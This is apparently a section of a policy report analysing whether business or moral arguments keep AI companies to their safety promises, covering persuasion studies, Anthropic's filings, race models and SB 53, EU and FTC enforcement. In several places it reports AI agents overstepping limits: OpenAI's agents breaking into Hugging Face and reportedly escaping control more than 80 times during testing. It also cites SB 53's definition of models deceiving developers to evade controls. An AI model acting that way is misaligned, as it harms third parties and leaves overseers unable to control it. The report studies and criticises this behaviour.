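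Moral language can also backfire. John List and Fatemeh Momeni hired people for tedious tasks, and the workers who were told that their employer was donating to UNICEF cheated more. According to Chicago Booth, the researchers' explanation is that doing good improved the workers' view of themselves and made them feel entitled to behave a little worse. A company that thinks of itself as unusually responsible could behave worse for the same reason, though an experiment on shirking is rather indirect evidence of that.

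### Why the results differ

The studies asked different people to do different things, which accounts for much of the disagreement between them.

| Participants | What they did | What worked better |
|---|---|---|
| 88 employees and their managers | reported a past attempt at persuasion | moral language linked to the company's mission |
| 170 adults imagining they were supervisors | rated how persuasive an employee was | the economic argument |
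| 210 professionals | stated their intentions and judged imaginary investments | neither for intentions; responsibility for costly investments that brought no reputational gain |
| 70 students | divided up to $10 between themselves and a charity | trees, but only among supporters |
| 76 managers | set an imaginary budget | trees, but only among supporters |
| Facebook users with an interest in business or sustainability | clicked on a story | the non-financial stories |
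| Online workers and undergraduates | rated a company's trustworthiness | a business reason for investors, and no business reason for employees |
| About 2,500 people, mainly job seekers and students | said whether they would feel they belonged | no reason at all, where the researchers tested it |

The sharpest conflict is that Mayer's imaginary supervisors preferred the economic argument, while the same argument made professionals in the INSEAD study less willing to approve some investments. But the professionals turned down measures that offered the company no benefit, whereas the supervisors were considering a technology that the employee could defend on economic grounds. People can reasonably accept a financial argument when there is a financial benefit and reject a measure when there isn't one.

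The results also depend on how researchers measure persuasion. When people judge which argument is more persuasive, they tend to choose the business case, perhaps because they are thinking about what ought to convince a manager. The supervisors made this kind of judgment, and the INSEAD professionals made a similar one when they estimated how hard it would be to engage businesses. The business case's advantage disappears when people say what they would do themselves. A manager who asks colleagues which argument to use on the board may therefore get bad advice, even if the colleagues answer honestly.

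Moral appeals seem to work mainly on people who already agree with them. The trees made no significant difference to sceptics, and the Facebook audience included people the researchers had chosen for their interest in sustainability. This is a serious limitation in a company, where sceptics can outnumber supporters, as they did by 52 to 24 among the managers in the tree experiment. A moral appeal may still help managers who support the cause to act on that support, but it is unlikely to convert anyone.

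A moral case might also make opponents more hostile. UNSW BusinessThink's *Why good sustainability proposals die in the boardroom* warns that climate proposals can shift a board's discussion from numbers to political values. It suggests presenting the same proposal as a way to cut costs and make the company more resilient, ideally with the support of a respected finance or operations leader. This is advice, not experimental evidence, but it fits Mayer's finding that moral language works poorly when it has no connection to the organisation's own values. A board that sees climate policy as a political cause it doesn't share would be an extreme case.

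Finally, results that favour the business case may be underrepresented in the published studies. Most of these researchers set out to challenge the business case, and an experiment that confirmed what people in business already believed would have been less interesting to publish.

The evidence is strong enough to reject the common assumption that a business case is always the safest way to persuade managers, but much weaker on what to do instead. A sensible approach would be to present the financial benefits where they exist, show managers what the measure would achieve and connect it to something the company already says it stands for. The best evidence that financial and moral arguments can work together comes from only 23 students, who saw both dollars and trees.

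### What happens after a manager agrees

All of this evidence is about whether people agree to a measure in the first place. None of the experiments tracked whether participants stuck to their decisions. Luederitz and colleagues say that their study measured initial interest, not long-term commitment. Church and colleagues studied a single decision and leave it to later research to test whether the effect of thinking in trees would fade as managers got used to it.

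Commitments made for moral reasons may last longer, because a manager who adopted a measure for profit has a reason to drop it when it stops being profitable, but the evidence for this is weak. The INSEAD experiment gives it some support, since people who had heard the business case were the quickest to turn down investments that didn't pay. But they were judging different investments on the same day, and no one asked them to abandon something they had already agreed to. Glyphy's blog post *Why the ‘business case’ for diversity isn’t working* is more relevant. It reports that when an organisation performs badly, people who believe in the business case are more likely to support cutting its diversity programmes. The post is a second-hand summary and deserves little weight, but the kind of study it describes would help answer the question.

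The opposite inference is also reasonable, because a profitable measure can survive a change of leadership that would end one adopted for moral reasons. A boiler that saves fuel keeps saving it every year, whoever runs the hospital. If a manager agreed to buy the boiler out of guilt, the guilt may fade, or the manager may leave.

For AI companies, the cost of a particular safety measure probably matters more than whether the argument for it is economic or moral. Red-teaming can prevent an embarrassing failure and reassure customers, so a business case for it could remain convincing for years. A pause is closer to the investments that the INSEAD participants rejected, because it loses sales and may bring no credit if outsiders never learn what the company avoided. Arguing that safety is good for business may make it easier to get a company to pledge a pause, but managers who judge the pause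 by that standard will see it as a mistake when it comes due.

That is a guess from experiments with much smaller stakes. The students gave up a few dollars, and the executives gave up nothing. The head of an AI company who agrees to a pause may lose billions and have to explain the decision to investors, and a better choice of words may not matter much then.

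## How do AI companies justify safety, and which promises do they keep?

AI companies give four main reasons for their safety work. They say that it wins customers and staff, that it prevents expensive accidents, that they owe it to the public, and that a careful company has to build the most advanced models if it wants to influence how others build theirs. An experiment can present the business and moral arguments to separate groups of managers, but heads of AI companies usually make both in the same essay.

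### Safety sells

Anthropic has developed the business argument furthest, and calls it the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the company wanted to "make safety something on which AI companies compete".

Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explained how this is supposed to work. Many recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it is known for. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and once a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls these "market-like forces" and compares them to Adam Smith's invisible hand, because nobody has to coordinate them.

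This account of how visible practices spread is plausible because few people can build frontier models. But the evidence for it is Amodei's own experience of recruiting, and candidates can only respond to what they can see. They can find out whether a company has published a safety framework, but not how long its testers had with the last model. A rival that is losing candidates may therefore only need to publish a policy to stop losing them. The race could lead companies to adopt safety practices much faster than they implement them.

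If job candidates reward good safety practices, they should also penalize companies for dropping them. Some should therefore have turned Anthropic down, and told its rivals why, after it withdrew its pause pledge in February 2026. It is hard to tell from outside whether any did.

Anthropic makes a version of the same argument to investors. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report on the company's plans to go public, the founders present their devotion to the mission as a competitive advantage that attracts talent. They also warn that drifting from the mission under competitive pressure could damage the culture they credit for the company's success.

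Other companies talk more about trust. At the signing of the September accord, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said, "Safety is how trust is earned" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the accord's controls are meant to give customers and the public confidence that the technology works as intended, and Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg also hoped for more public confidence.

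A safety measure that makes money by reassuring customers is profitable whether or not it works, as long as customers can't tell the difference. Demand for safety therefore gives companies a reason to be safe when buyers inspect the measures themselves, but only a reason to talk about safety when buyers rely on what they've heard.

### Safety prevents expensive accidents

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, has the fullest list of ways an accident could harm an AI company. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* counts 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 pages in the filing by Anthropic's rival SpaceX. Anthropic warns that models could develop too fast for adequate safeguards, and that the resulting incidents, regulation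 or loss of reputation "could adversely affect our business". The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes a passage saying the company might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense". People harmed by its models could also sue.

Anthropic adds that a serious accident at any frontier developer could bring "broad reputational damage to the AI industry". This worry, which the chemical companies also had after Bhopal, gives each company a reason to want its rivals to be careful too.

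These pages show that Anthropic has strong financial reasons to avoid accidents, but not that it acts for those reasons. Securities law requires companies to list what could hurt shareholders, so even a company with purely moral motives would have to present every danger in the list as a danger to shareholders, in much the same way.

OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu. The delay was less expensive than it sounds, because OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time and would not have been left short of money. The sale might also have gone badly during a run of break-ins by OpenAI's own agents.

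### Safety as a duty

The same filing contains the moral case. Anthropic defines its "Company Purpose" as developing advanced AI "for the benefit of humanity", and Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counts 42 uses of the term. The company writes that it "cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose". In their letter to shareholders, the founders call Anthropic a "deeply values-driven organization".

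In his September essay, Amodei made the stronger claim that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit". This is moral framing in the strict sense, because it describes what the company will do when prudence and profit conflict. A company's record could also contradict such a claim.

Eastland notes that the accord has no legal weight. When President Trump called it "morally binding," he was describing how it binds the signatories, not why its measures are worth adopting. In their own text, the signatories appeal to customers' trust in one sentence and to "a safe future for everyone" in another. A company that makes a promise purely to please its customers can still owe it to people to keep the promise, because it gave its word. Its original reason may then be a poor guide to whether it will keep the promise when the customers lose interest.

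### Staying at the frontier

Anthropic's fourth reason is that a safety-minded company can do more good by leading the field than by staying out of it. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that Anthropic believed leading on safety required building advanced models as well as writing about them. Amodei still holds this view. He writes that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian states, while building it too fast would be "reckless". He thinks Anthropic can make the total risk from AI smaller than it would be without the company.

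He concedes that the race to the top works better for the company in the lead, but that such a company "also accelerates the field". If Anthropic improves its rivals' safety practices a little and speeds up their model development a lot, its presence could make things worse, and nobody has measured either effect.

This argument makes commercial success part of the moral case. If Anthropic does good by leading, then every lost customer is also a small loss for safety, and almost any product launch can be defended on moral grounds. The argument would be more convincing if Anthropic said in advance what evidence would persuade it that its presence was making things worse. Amodei does say that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI can't be built safely, but the company would make that judgment itself.

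His view of slowing down has changed. He now says that a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023, because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. By September 2026 he thought companies had to slow down, because AI had begun to help build its successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He argued that coordination would let developers slow down without losing commercial advantage. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "must be pursued very carefully, if at all".

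Anthropic's filing for investors came about six weeks later. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer thezvi reads it as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. In November, Amodei proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. The three positions can be reconciled, since a company may think it has to do something until the law stops everyone from doing it. But reading only the filing would give a very different idea of Anthropic's intentions from reading only the essays.

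Critics suspect a simpler, commercial motive. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when it called for the race to slow down, though he grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, lists "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one reading of the essay but prefers to take Amodei's worries at face value. Quartz had already called an essay Amodei wrote that January a "positioning statement".

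The critics are right that a joint slowdown hurts the leading company least, because it keeps its lead. By the same reasoning, companies that are behind should object, but OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", as reported in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also supported the proposal. Their support counts a little against the cynical reading, but agreeing with an essay doesn't commit either company to slowing down, and one of Amodei's two reasons for writing it was the break-in by OpenAI's own agents.

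### Do companies keep the promises that pay?

We can judge companies' motives without relying on their stated reasons by looking at which promises they keep. If they act for business reasons, we would expect them to keep the profitable promises and neglect the ones that only cost them money.

The 2024 scores for the White House commitments give this some support. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, all sixteen signatories reported what their models can do, which is "clearly incentivized by market forces". Nine got credit for sharing information with other companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, by agreeing to let a federal institute test their models. Even OpenAI, which had the highest total, missed the point for reporting its model's limitations.

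Weight security scored lowest of all the commitments, even though every developer has a selfish reason to protect its weights. A stolen model is a direct loss to the company that paid to train it, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns investors about hackers, state-backed spies and people who take jobs at the company under false identities.

Secrecy explains much of the puzzle, because the researchers gave credit only for published evidence. A company that promises to report on a model's abilities keeps that promise by publishing the report, but it can secure its model weights without publishing anything. Securing the weights is in its commercial interest, while describing the security measures brings in few customers and may help a thief.

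The table below shows separately whether each measure benefits the company financially and whether publishing it does. The answers are rough judgements, and the last column shows the average score.

| Promise | Does doing it pay? | Does publishing it pay? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting what models can do | yes | yes | 100% |
| Rewarding outsiders who find flaws | probably | yes | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | yes | hardly | 17% or 23% |
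| Sharing information with government | not much in 2024 | a little | 12.5% |

The low score for model weights is therefore weak evidence against the idea that companies do what is profitable, and it fits quite well with the idea that they publish information when doing so is profitable.

Rewards for outsiders who report flaws are a better counterexample. Outsiders have to know about a scheme to use it, so secrecy can't explain a low score, and the researchers found it surprising that eight companies scored zero. These schemes may be less profitable than they seem. Although they find flaws cheaply, the company also has to pay for the reports, fix what they reveal and risk embarrassment if they leak. But the theory doesn't predict much if we can always decide after the fact that a neglected promise must have been unprofitable.

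Whether a promise benefits the company that makes it can also change. According to EY, several leading developers agreed in May 2026 to give the US government access to their models before release. Such agreements had been rare two years earlier. The government had since started to ask for access, and agreeing could help companies avoid regulation, though they may also have become more public-spirited.

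The other half of the theory, that companies drop promises that cost them money and bring them no benefit, has one strong example. Anthropic kept its safeguards against misuse for weapons, whose cost it called reasonable, but withdrew its promise to pause when pausing looked ruinous. However, Anthropic argued that pausing alone would make the world less safe, which would also explain these choices. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to study a promise that is expensive for the company and clearly useful even if no rival copies it.

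### Four more weeks of testing

The following example shows where the business case stops justifying safety work. Larkfield, the invented company that cut its testers' time, is deciding whether to hold back a model for four more weeks of testing and repairs. The numbers are assumptions, chosen to be realistic.

The delay costs $400 million, mostly in lost sales. A company the size of Anthropic, whose revenue thezvi puts at $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, would take in that much in a little over two days. The tests cut the chance of a serious accident from 1% to 0.5%. Amodei fears that a swarm of misaligned agents could soon do "hundreds of billions of dollars" of damage, so suppose the accident would cost other people $200 billion. Suppose it would also cost Larkfield $40 billion in lost customers and repairs to the model, and suppose for now that no court would make Larkfield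 compensate anyone.

On average, the delay then saves Larkfield $200 million (0.5% of $40 billion) and other people $1 billion (0.5% of $200 billion). Because the delay costs Larkfield $400 million, the company loses $200 million on average, while the world as a whole, including Larkfield, gains $800 million.

A moral reason has to add some weight for other people's losses. Call the weight *w*, where 0 means that Larkfield ignores them and 1 means that it counts a stranger's dollar like its own. With *C* for the cost of the delay, *p* for the reduction in the chance of an accident, *B* for Larkfield's loss in an accident and *H* for everyone else's, Larkfield should delay if

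*C* < *p* × (*B* + *w* × *H*)

| Cost of the delay | Gain or loss to Larkfield | Weight needed to justify the delay |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | gains $100 million | none |
| $400 million | loses $200 million | more than 0.2 |
| $1 billion | loses $800 million | more than 0.8 |
| $1.5 billion | loses $1.3 billion | more than 1.3 |

If a delay costs $100 million, the business case is enough, and a moral argument is harmless but unnecessary. At $400 million, managers only have to value a stranger's dollar at a bit more than 20 cents to justify the delay. At $1.5 billion, even managers who count everyone equally would release the model on time. Only a different kind of moral reason would stop them, such as the view that a company has no right to expose strangers to a catastrophe they never agreed to risk, whatever the costs and benefits. A pause pledge without a competitor clause comes close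 to this view because it requires the company to stop if the safeguards aren't ready and sets no limit on the cost.

Suppose delaying a model's launch to run safety tests would cost a company $100 million, and then a rival announces a launch for the same month, which raises the cost to $400 million. The business case for the tests disappears, so a manager who agreed to them only because they were profitable has no reason left to run them, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

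The probabilities are also uncertain. If the tests cut the risk by a full percentage point, Larkfield saves an expected $400 million and breaks even. But nobody can measure the difference between half a point and a whole one for an accident that has never happened, so a manager who wants to launch can nearly always make a business case for it.

Legal liability could partly substitute for moral motives. If courts made Larkfield pay for all the damage, it would save $1.2 billion on average by testing, and the business case would support even the $1 billion delay. But a company can't pay more than it has. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, which is less than the damage in this example. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* says, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the company told investors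 it might be unable to insure itself against damages that large. Once an accident is big enough to bankrupt a company, a bigger one costs the company nothing extra. The business case therefore accounts least well for the accidents that safety frameworks are mainly meant to prevent.

### What public statements can reveal

Anthropic's statements in the autumn of 2026 suited their audiences. thezvi reads the filing as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which is roughly what a cautious investor would like to hear. In November, Amodei told the general public that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Both could be true, but an outsider would need to know what the company would have earned otherwise to check Amodei's claim.

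Counting moral words doesn't help much either. "Company Purpose" appears 42 times partly because it is a defined term, which lawyers repeat. A company that has disclosed a danger is harder to sue if the harm occurs, so warning investors about human extinction can serve the company's interests even though it looks like candour against them.

The companies' statements can't show whether moral arguments for safety lead to better behavior than business arguments do. The leading companies use both, so there are no separate groups to compare.

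The commitments a company offers to carry out alone are more useful to examine. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators by itself, but left the slowdown to agreements with other companies and governments. A company that cared only about profit would make the same division, because hosting evaluators costs less than slowing down, but so would a company that sincerely thought slowing down alone was useless. In November he announced voluntary first steps towards the rest of his proposals, which include limits on the speed of development. If those steps delay a model that Anthropic could have sold, they will be much better evidence of its motives than either essay.

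## What makes a voluntary commitment last?

A company can sincerely promise to be careful and still drop the promise when a rival is about to overtake it. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) modelled an AI race mathematically in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*. In their model, voluntary agreements work well if someone punishes companies that sign one and then break it. Real AI companies have rarely faced such penalties, though some governments have begun to introduce them.

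### A race with an optional agreement

Two companies race to develop a product. In every round, each company either follows safety precautions or skips them. A careful company pays *c* and completes one step of development, while a careless one pays nothing and completes *s* steps, where *s* is more than 1. They share a market worth *b* per round, and the faster company gets the larger share. The first to complete *W* steps wins a prize *B*, or each gets half if they finish together. If a careless company wins, there is a chance *r* that a disaster wipes out everything it has earned.

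In their main examples, Han and colleagues set *c* at 1, *s* at 1.5, *b* at 4, *W* at 100 and *B* at 10,000. With a 60% chance of disaster, the companies earn these amounts per round on average:

| Situation | Calculation | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a careful rival | 10,000/200 + 4/2 − 1 | 51 |
| Careful, with a careless rival | 4/2.5 − 1 | 0.6 |
| Careless, with a careful rival | 0.4 × (1.5 × 10,000/100 + 1.5 × 4/2.5) | 61 |
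| Careless, with a careless rival | 0.4 × (1.5 × 10,000/200 + 4/2) | 30.8 |

(A careless company finishes in two-thirds of the rounds, so the prize is worth 1.5 times as much per round.)

If its rival is careful, a company earns 61 by being careless and 51 by being careful. If its rival is careless, the company earns 30.8 by being careless and 0.6 by being careful. Each company therefore earns more by skipping the precautions, whatever the other does, so both end up with 30.8 instead of the 51 they would each earn if both were careful.

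With these numbers, the problem arises when the chance of disaster is between about 33% (1 − 1/*s*) and 78% (1 − 1/(3*s*)). Below that range, two careless companies earn more than two careful ones. Above it, companies that learn from one another's results become careful without an agreement.

Han and colleagues then let the companies sign an agreement, before the race, to be careful in every round. Signing costs each company a small amount per round, and the agreement takes effect only if both sign. An honest signatory is careful if its rival has also signed and careless otherwise.

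If there is no penalty for breaking an agreement, it can leave a company that keeps its word worse off than no agreement would. Suppose one company signs and then skips the precautions. It earns 61, while its honest partner earns 0.6. The partner would have earned 30.8 if it had refused to sign.

In the model, a company that breaks its promise is penalised with slower development. If the penalty cuts its speed from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5, it falls behind its careful partner, loses the race and earns at most its share of the market, about 1.3 per round. Keeping its promise would have earned it 51 per round, minus the cost of signing. Refusing to sign would have earned it 30.8, because its rival would have skipped the precautions too. Signing and keeping the promise is therefore the best choice as long as signing costs less than about 20 per round.

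Han and colleagues calculated which behaviour would spread in a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing better. In the lower part of the problem range, most players came to sign, keep their promises and punish partners who broke theirs. Most were careful without signing when the risk was higher, and most refused to sign and skipped the precautions when it was low. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) contrasts this with a penalty for all careless companies, whether or not they had signed. That penalty also reduced carelessness in the problem range, but it discouraged risk-taking at low risk, where it is beneficial in the model.

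This last result is the "over-regulation" of the paper's title, and it is a weak argument against regulating AI because the model includes only the racing companies' earnings. At a 20% chance of disaster, two careless companies earn 61.6 each and two careful ones earn 51 each, so carelessness looks better. But in the model, a disaster harms only the company that caused it. If it also harmed people outside the race, the range in which carelessness looks better would shrink and might disappear.

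The case for punishing broken promises doesn't rest on that assumption, but it does depend on who imposes the penalty. In one version of the model, the betrayed partner imposes it and is slowed down as well. When the penalty slowed the partner as much as the cheat, some cheats survived. In the other version, an institution outside the race imposes the penalty, and the partner loses nothing. Competing AI companies would probably be poor enforcers, even without the antitrust law that limited the chemical industry's trade association.

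### Where real companies differ from the model

In practice, even a company may not know what its AI systems are doing, whereas the theoretical model assumes that cheating is always visible. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If a state with subpoena power struggles to find out what happened, a rival that signed the same pledge has little chance of doing so.

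The modelled agreement also covers both companies in the race, since it takes effect only if both sign. The White House accord covers only the six companies that signed it, so it does not restrict DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. Han and colleagues expect broadly the same results with more companies, but they left agreements among many companies to future work.

A difference that matters more for whether a commitment lasts is that companies in the model can break an agreement but can't rewrite it. A real company that finds a promise too burdensome can usually publish a new version of its policy, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge, and the old promise then no longer applies.

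The penalty is also unrealistic because it starts in the round after the cheating and directly slows the cheater down. In practice, courts often take years, during which a company may release several generations of models, and a fine slows development only if it is large enough to affect the budget.

### A fine for breaking your own framework

California's Senate Bill 53 lets the state penalize AI companies that break safety promises they wrote themselves. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies in full to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence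 Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), but private citizens can't sue a company for ignoring its framework.

The words "comply with" are important because they may make it illegal for a company to break its own commitments. Larkfield, the invented company that promised its testers ten days and gave them three, would not have broken the law in 2024, but it might have in California in 2026.

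However, the law leaves the content of the promises almost entirely to the companies. A framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, such as setting risk thresholds and securing model weights, but the law doesn't require any particular thresholds. The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis written for lawmakers before the final vote, calls this a "very light-touch approach".

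SB 53 helps enforce the current version of a promise but does much less to make the promise last. A company can still withdraw a promise, though a developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. This improves on earlier practice, since xAI removed its capability thresholds in August 2025 without explanation. But less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic withdrew its general pledge to pause and explained its reasons at length.

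The reporting rules also have gaps. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or tell the relevant authorities within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most kinds of incident count only if someone has died or been injured, or if the harm came from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An AI agent could break into another company's computers and steal data without clearly meeting any of these conditions. The definition of a critical safety incident also includes a model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

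Lawmakers weakened the bill shortly before passing it. According to the California Legislature, the amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, and removed whistleblower protections for contractors. Three trade associations still called the fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked that companies get 60 days to correct mistakes before the state could fine them.

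The $1 million fine is tiny for the companies that matter most. Anthropic's reported revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $1 million about every eight minutes. Even for the smallest company the full law covers, the fine is 0.2% of annual revenue.

A $1 million fine would make little difference to Larkfield's decision about four more weeks of testing. In that example, the company was $200 million better off skipping the tests. If skipping them broke its framework, one fine would still leave it $199 million better off, even if California were certain to find out. The state would have to prove 200 violations to cancel out the gain.

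In February 2026 the law's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, said it was too soon to judge its effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The federal government might also override the law, because President Trump had issued an executive order two months earlier that sought a single national AI policy. A company that expects this to happen has less reason to reorganise its work around the law.

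### Europe's larger fines

Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but the AI Act applies to them either way. Signatories have a recognised way to show that they meet the Act's requirements, while companies that refuse to sign, as Meta did in 2025, have to show this by other means.

Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned its third-quarter revenue in every quarter, 3% of its annual turnover would be about $2 billion. If Larkfield were that size, a one-in-ten chance of such a fine would cancel out the $200 million it gained by skipping the tests. But a company could reasonably doubt that it would ever pay the maximum, and the Commission has had this power for only a few months.

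European law also partly addresses the problem of withdrawn promises, because a company that leaves the code still has the legal duties underlying it. But those duties are general and give developers a lot of say in which risks are acceptable.

### Suing over misleading claims

Governments can also treat a broken safety promise as a false statement to customers, which doesn't require an AI law. By the end of 2026, this approach had led to more public legal action than SB 53 had.

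The largest such case is California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure, closely monitored environments, but failed to follow its own internal policies. The state also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure comes from the company's own reports and does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

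The state brought its two claims under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. It is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, far less than the $1 million available under SB 53. But the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted eighty losses of control, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them. If it instead counted a million misled users, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion.

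California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order the company to test its models safely. Such an order would be closer to the penalty in the model than any fine. Carelessness gains a developer time in the race, and having to stop testing until its isolation worked would make it lose time.

Other plaintiffs have tried similar arguments. Four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in November under the same unfair competition law, seeking court orders (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). A month earlier, eight states had each sued OpenAI for marketing ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at risk (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026).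 Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that, besides changes to ChatGPT, the states want to restrict OpenAI's work on models that can improve themselves, unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. On 30 September 2026 it confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Two weeks later it subpoenaed both companies for documents, as CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the subpoenas cover security incidents, safeguards and marketing materials. The commission could use these documents to compare what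 a company told its customers with what it did.

Keith (2026) pointed out in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the FTC did not say whether it had found any violation when it confirmed the investigation. Even if it finds one, a large fine may be years away. In a first case about deception, the commission usually obtains an order to stop the deception, and can seek penalties if the company breaks the order. In 2011, Facebook settled an FTC case about its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the resulting order.

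The FTC might also be able to enforce the White House accord. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that by announcing their commitments publicly, the companies gave the commission a way to punish them if they broke their promises. But the institute also says that nobody has defined what makes a control "robust", specified which sanctions are available, or decided whether a company that passes its audit is safe from prosecution. It worries that this vagueness lets the government punish companies with little need for justification.

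A government that wants its companies to lead in AI may instead be reluctant to slow them down, and the companies know this. The FTC's chairman sits on the president's AI task force, which Engadget describes as more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulating it.

Deception law also works better for some promises than others. A customer might choose a chatbot because its maker says it is safe for teenagers, but it is harder to show that anyone bought a subscription because of a threshold for biological weapons. A statement about the present, such as "we monitor every test", is easier to prove false than a promise to take "appropriate" measures in the future.

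| Law | Main enforcer | What it can cost a company |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | up to $1 million per violation |
| California's unfair competition law | the attorney general, with private suits for court orders | $2,500 per violation, profits, and orders to change its conduct |
| The EU's AI Act | the European Commission | up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
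| US law on deceptive practices | the FTC | usually an order first, then penalties for breaking it |

### Precise wording and change logs

Companies can make their own promises harder to escape, most easily by writing them precisely. An employee, a journalist or a judge can learn exactly what to check from Larkfield's original "ten working days", but very little from its lawyers' softer wording.

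One objection to precise rules is that they are often wrong. Naver's sixfold rule, for example, was precise but had little to do with danger. A company can reduce this problem by committing to precise procedures and staying more flexible about the science. Nobody knows which test best detects a dangerous biological ability, but a company can still say how long the testing will last, who will do it and who will see the results. Precise procedures don't guarantee good tests, because a company that promised ten days of testing could keep its promise with a useless test.

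Change logs and marked-up copies show readers how a company has altered its commitments, but they don't stop it from weakening them. A company willing to take some criticism can weaken them anyway and disclose every change.

A notice period would do more to make a commitment last. If a company promised that no weaker rule would take effect for six months, it couldn't relax a threshold in the same month that a model crossed it. Employees, customers and legislators would also have time to object. Removing the notice period would itself take six months, unless the company openly broke its word. The drawback is that the company would be stuck with a bad rule for six months, which is a long time in AI. It could reduce this problem by letting stricter rules take effect immediately.

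### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Better wording is of limited use if nobody checks whether the company keeps its commitment. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, draws on the scholar Mark Bovens's idea that accountability requires someone outside an organisation to be able to see what it does, require it to justify itself, and impose consequences if the justification isn't good enough. Public documents help outsiders see what a company does. An auditor can help with that and with requiring a justification, but usually has no power to impose consequences.

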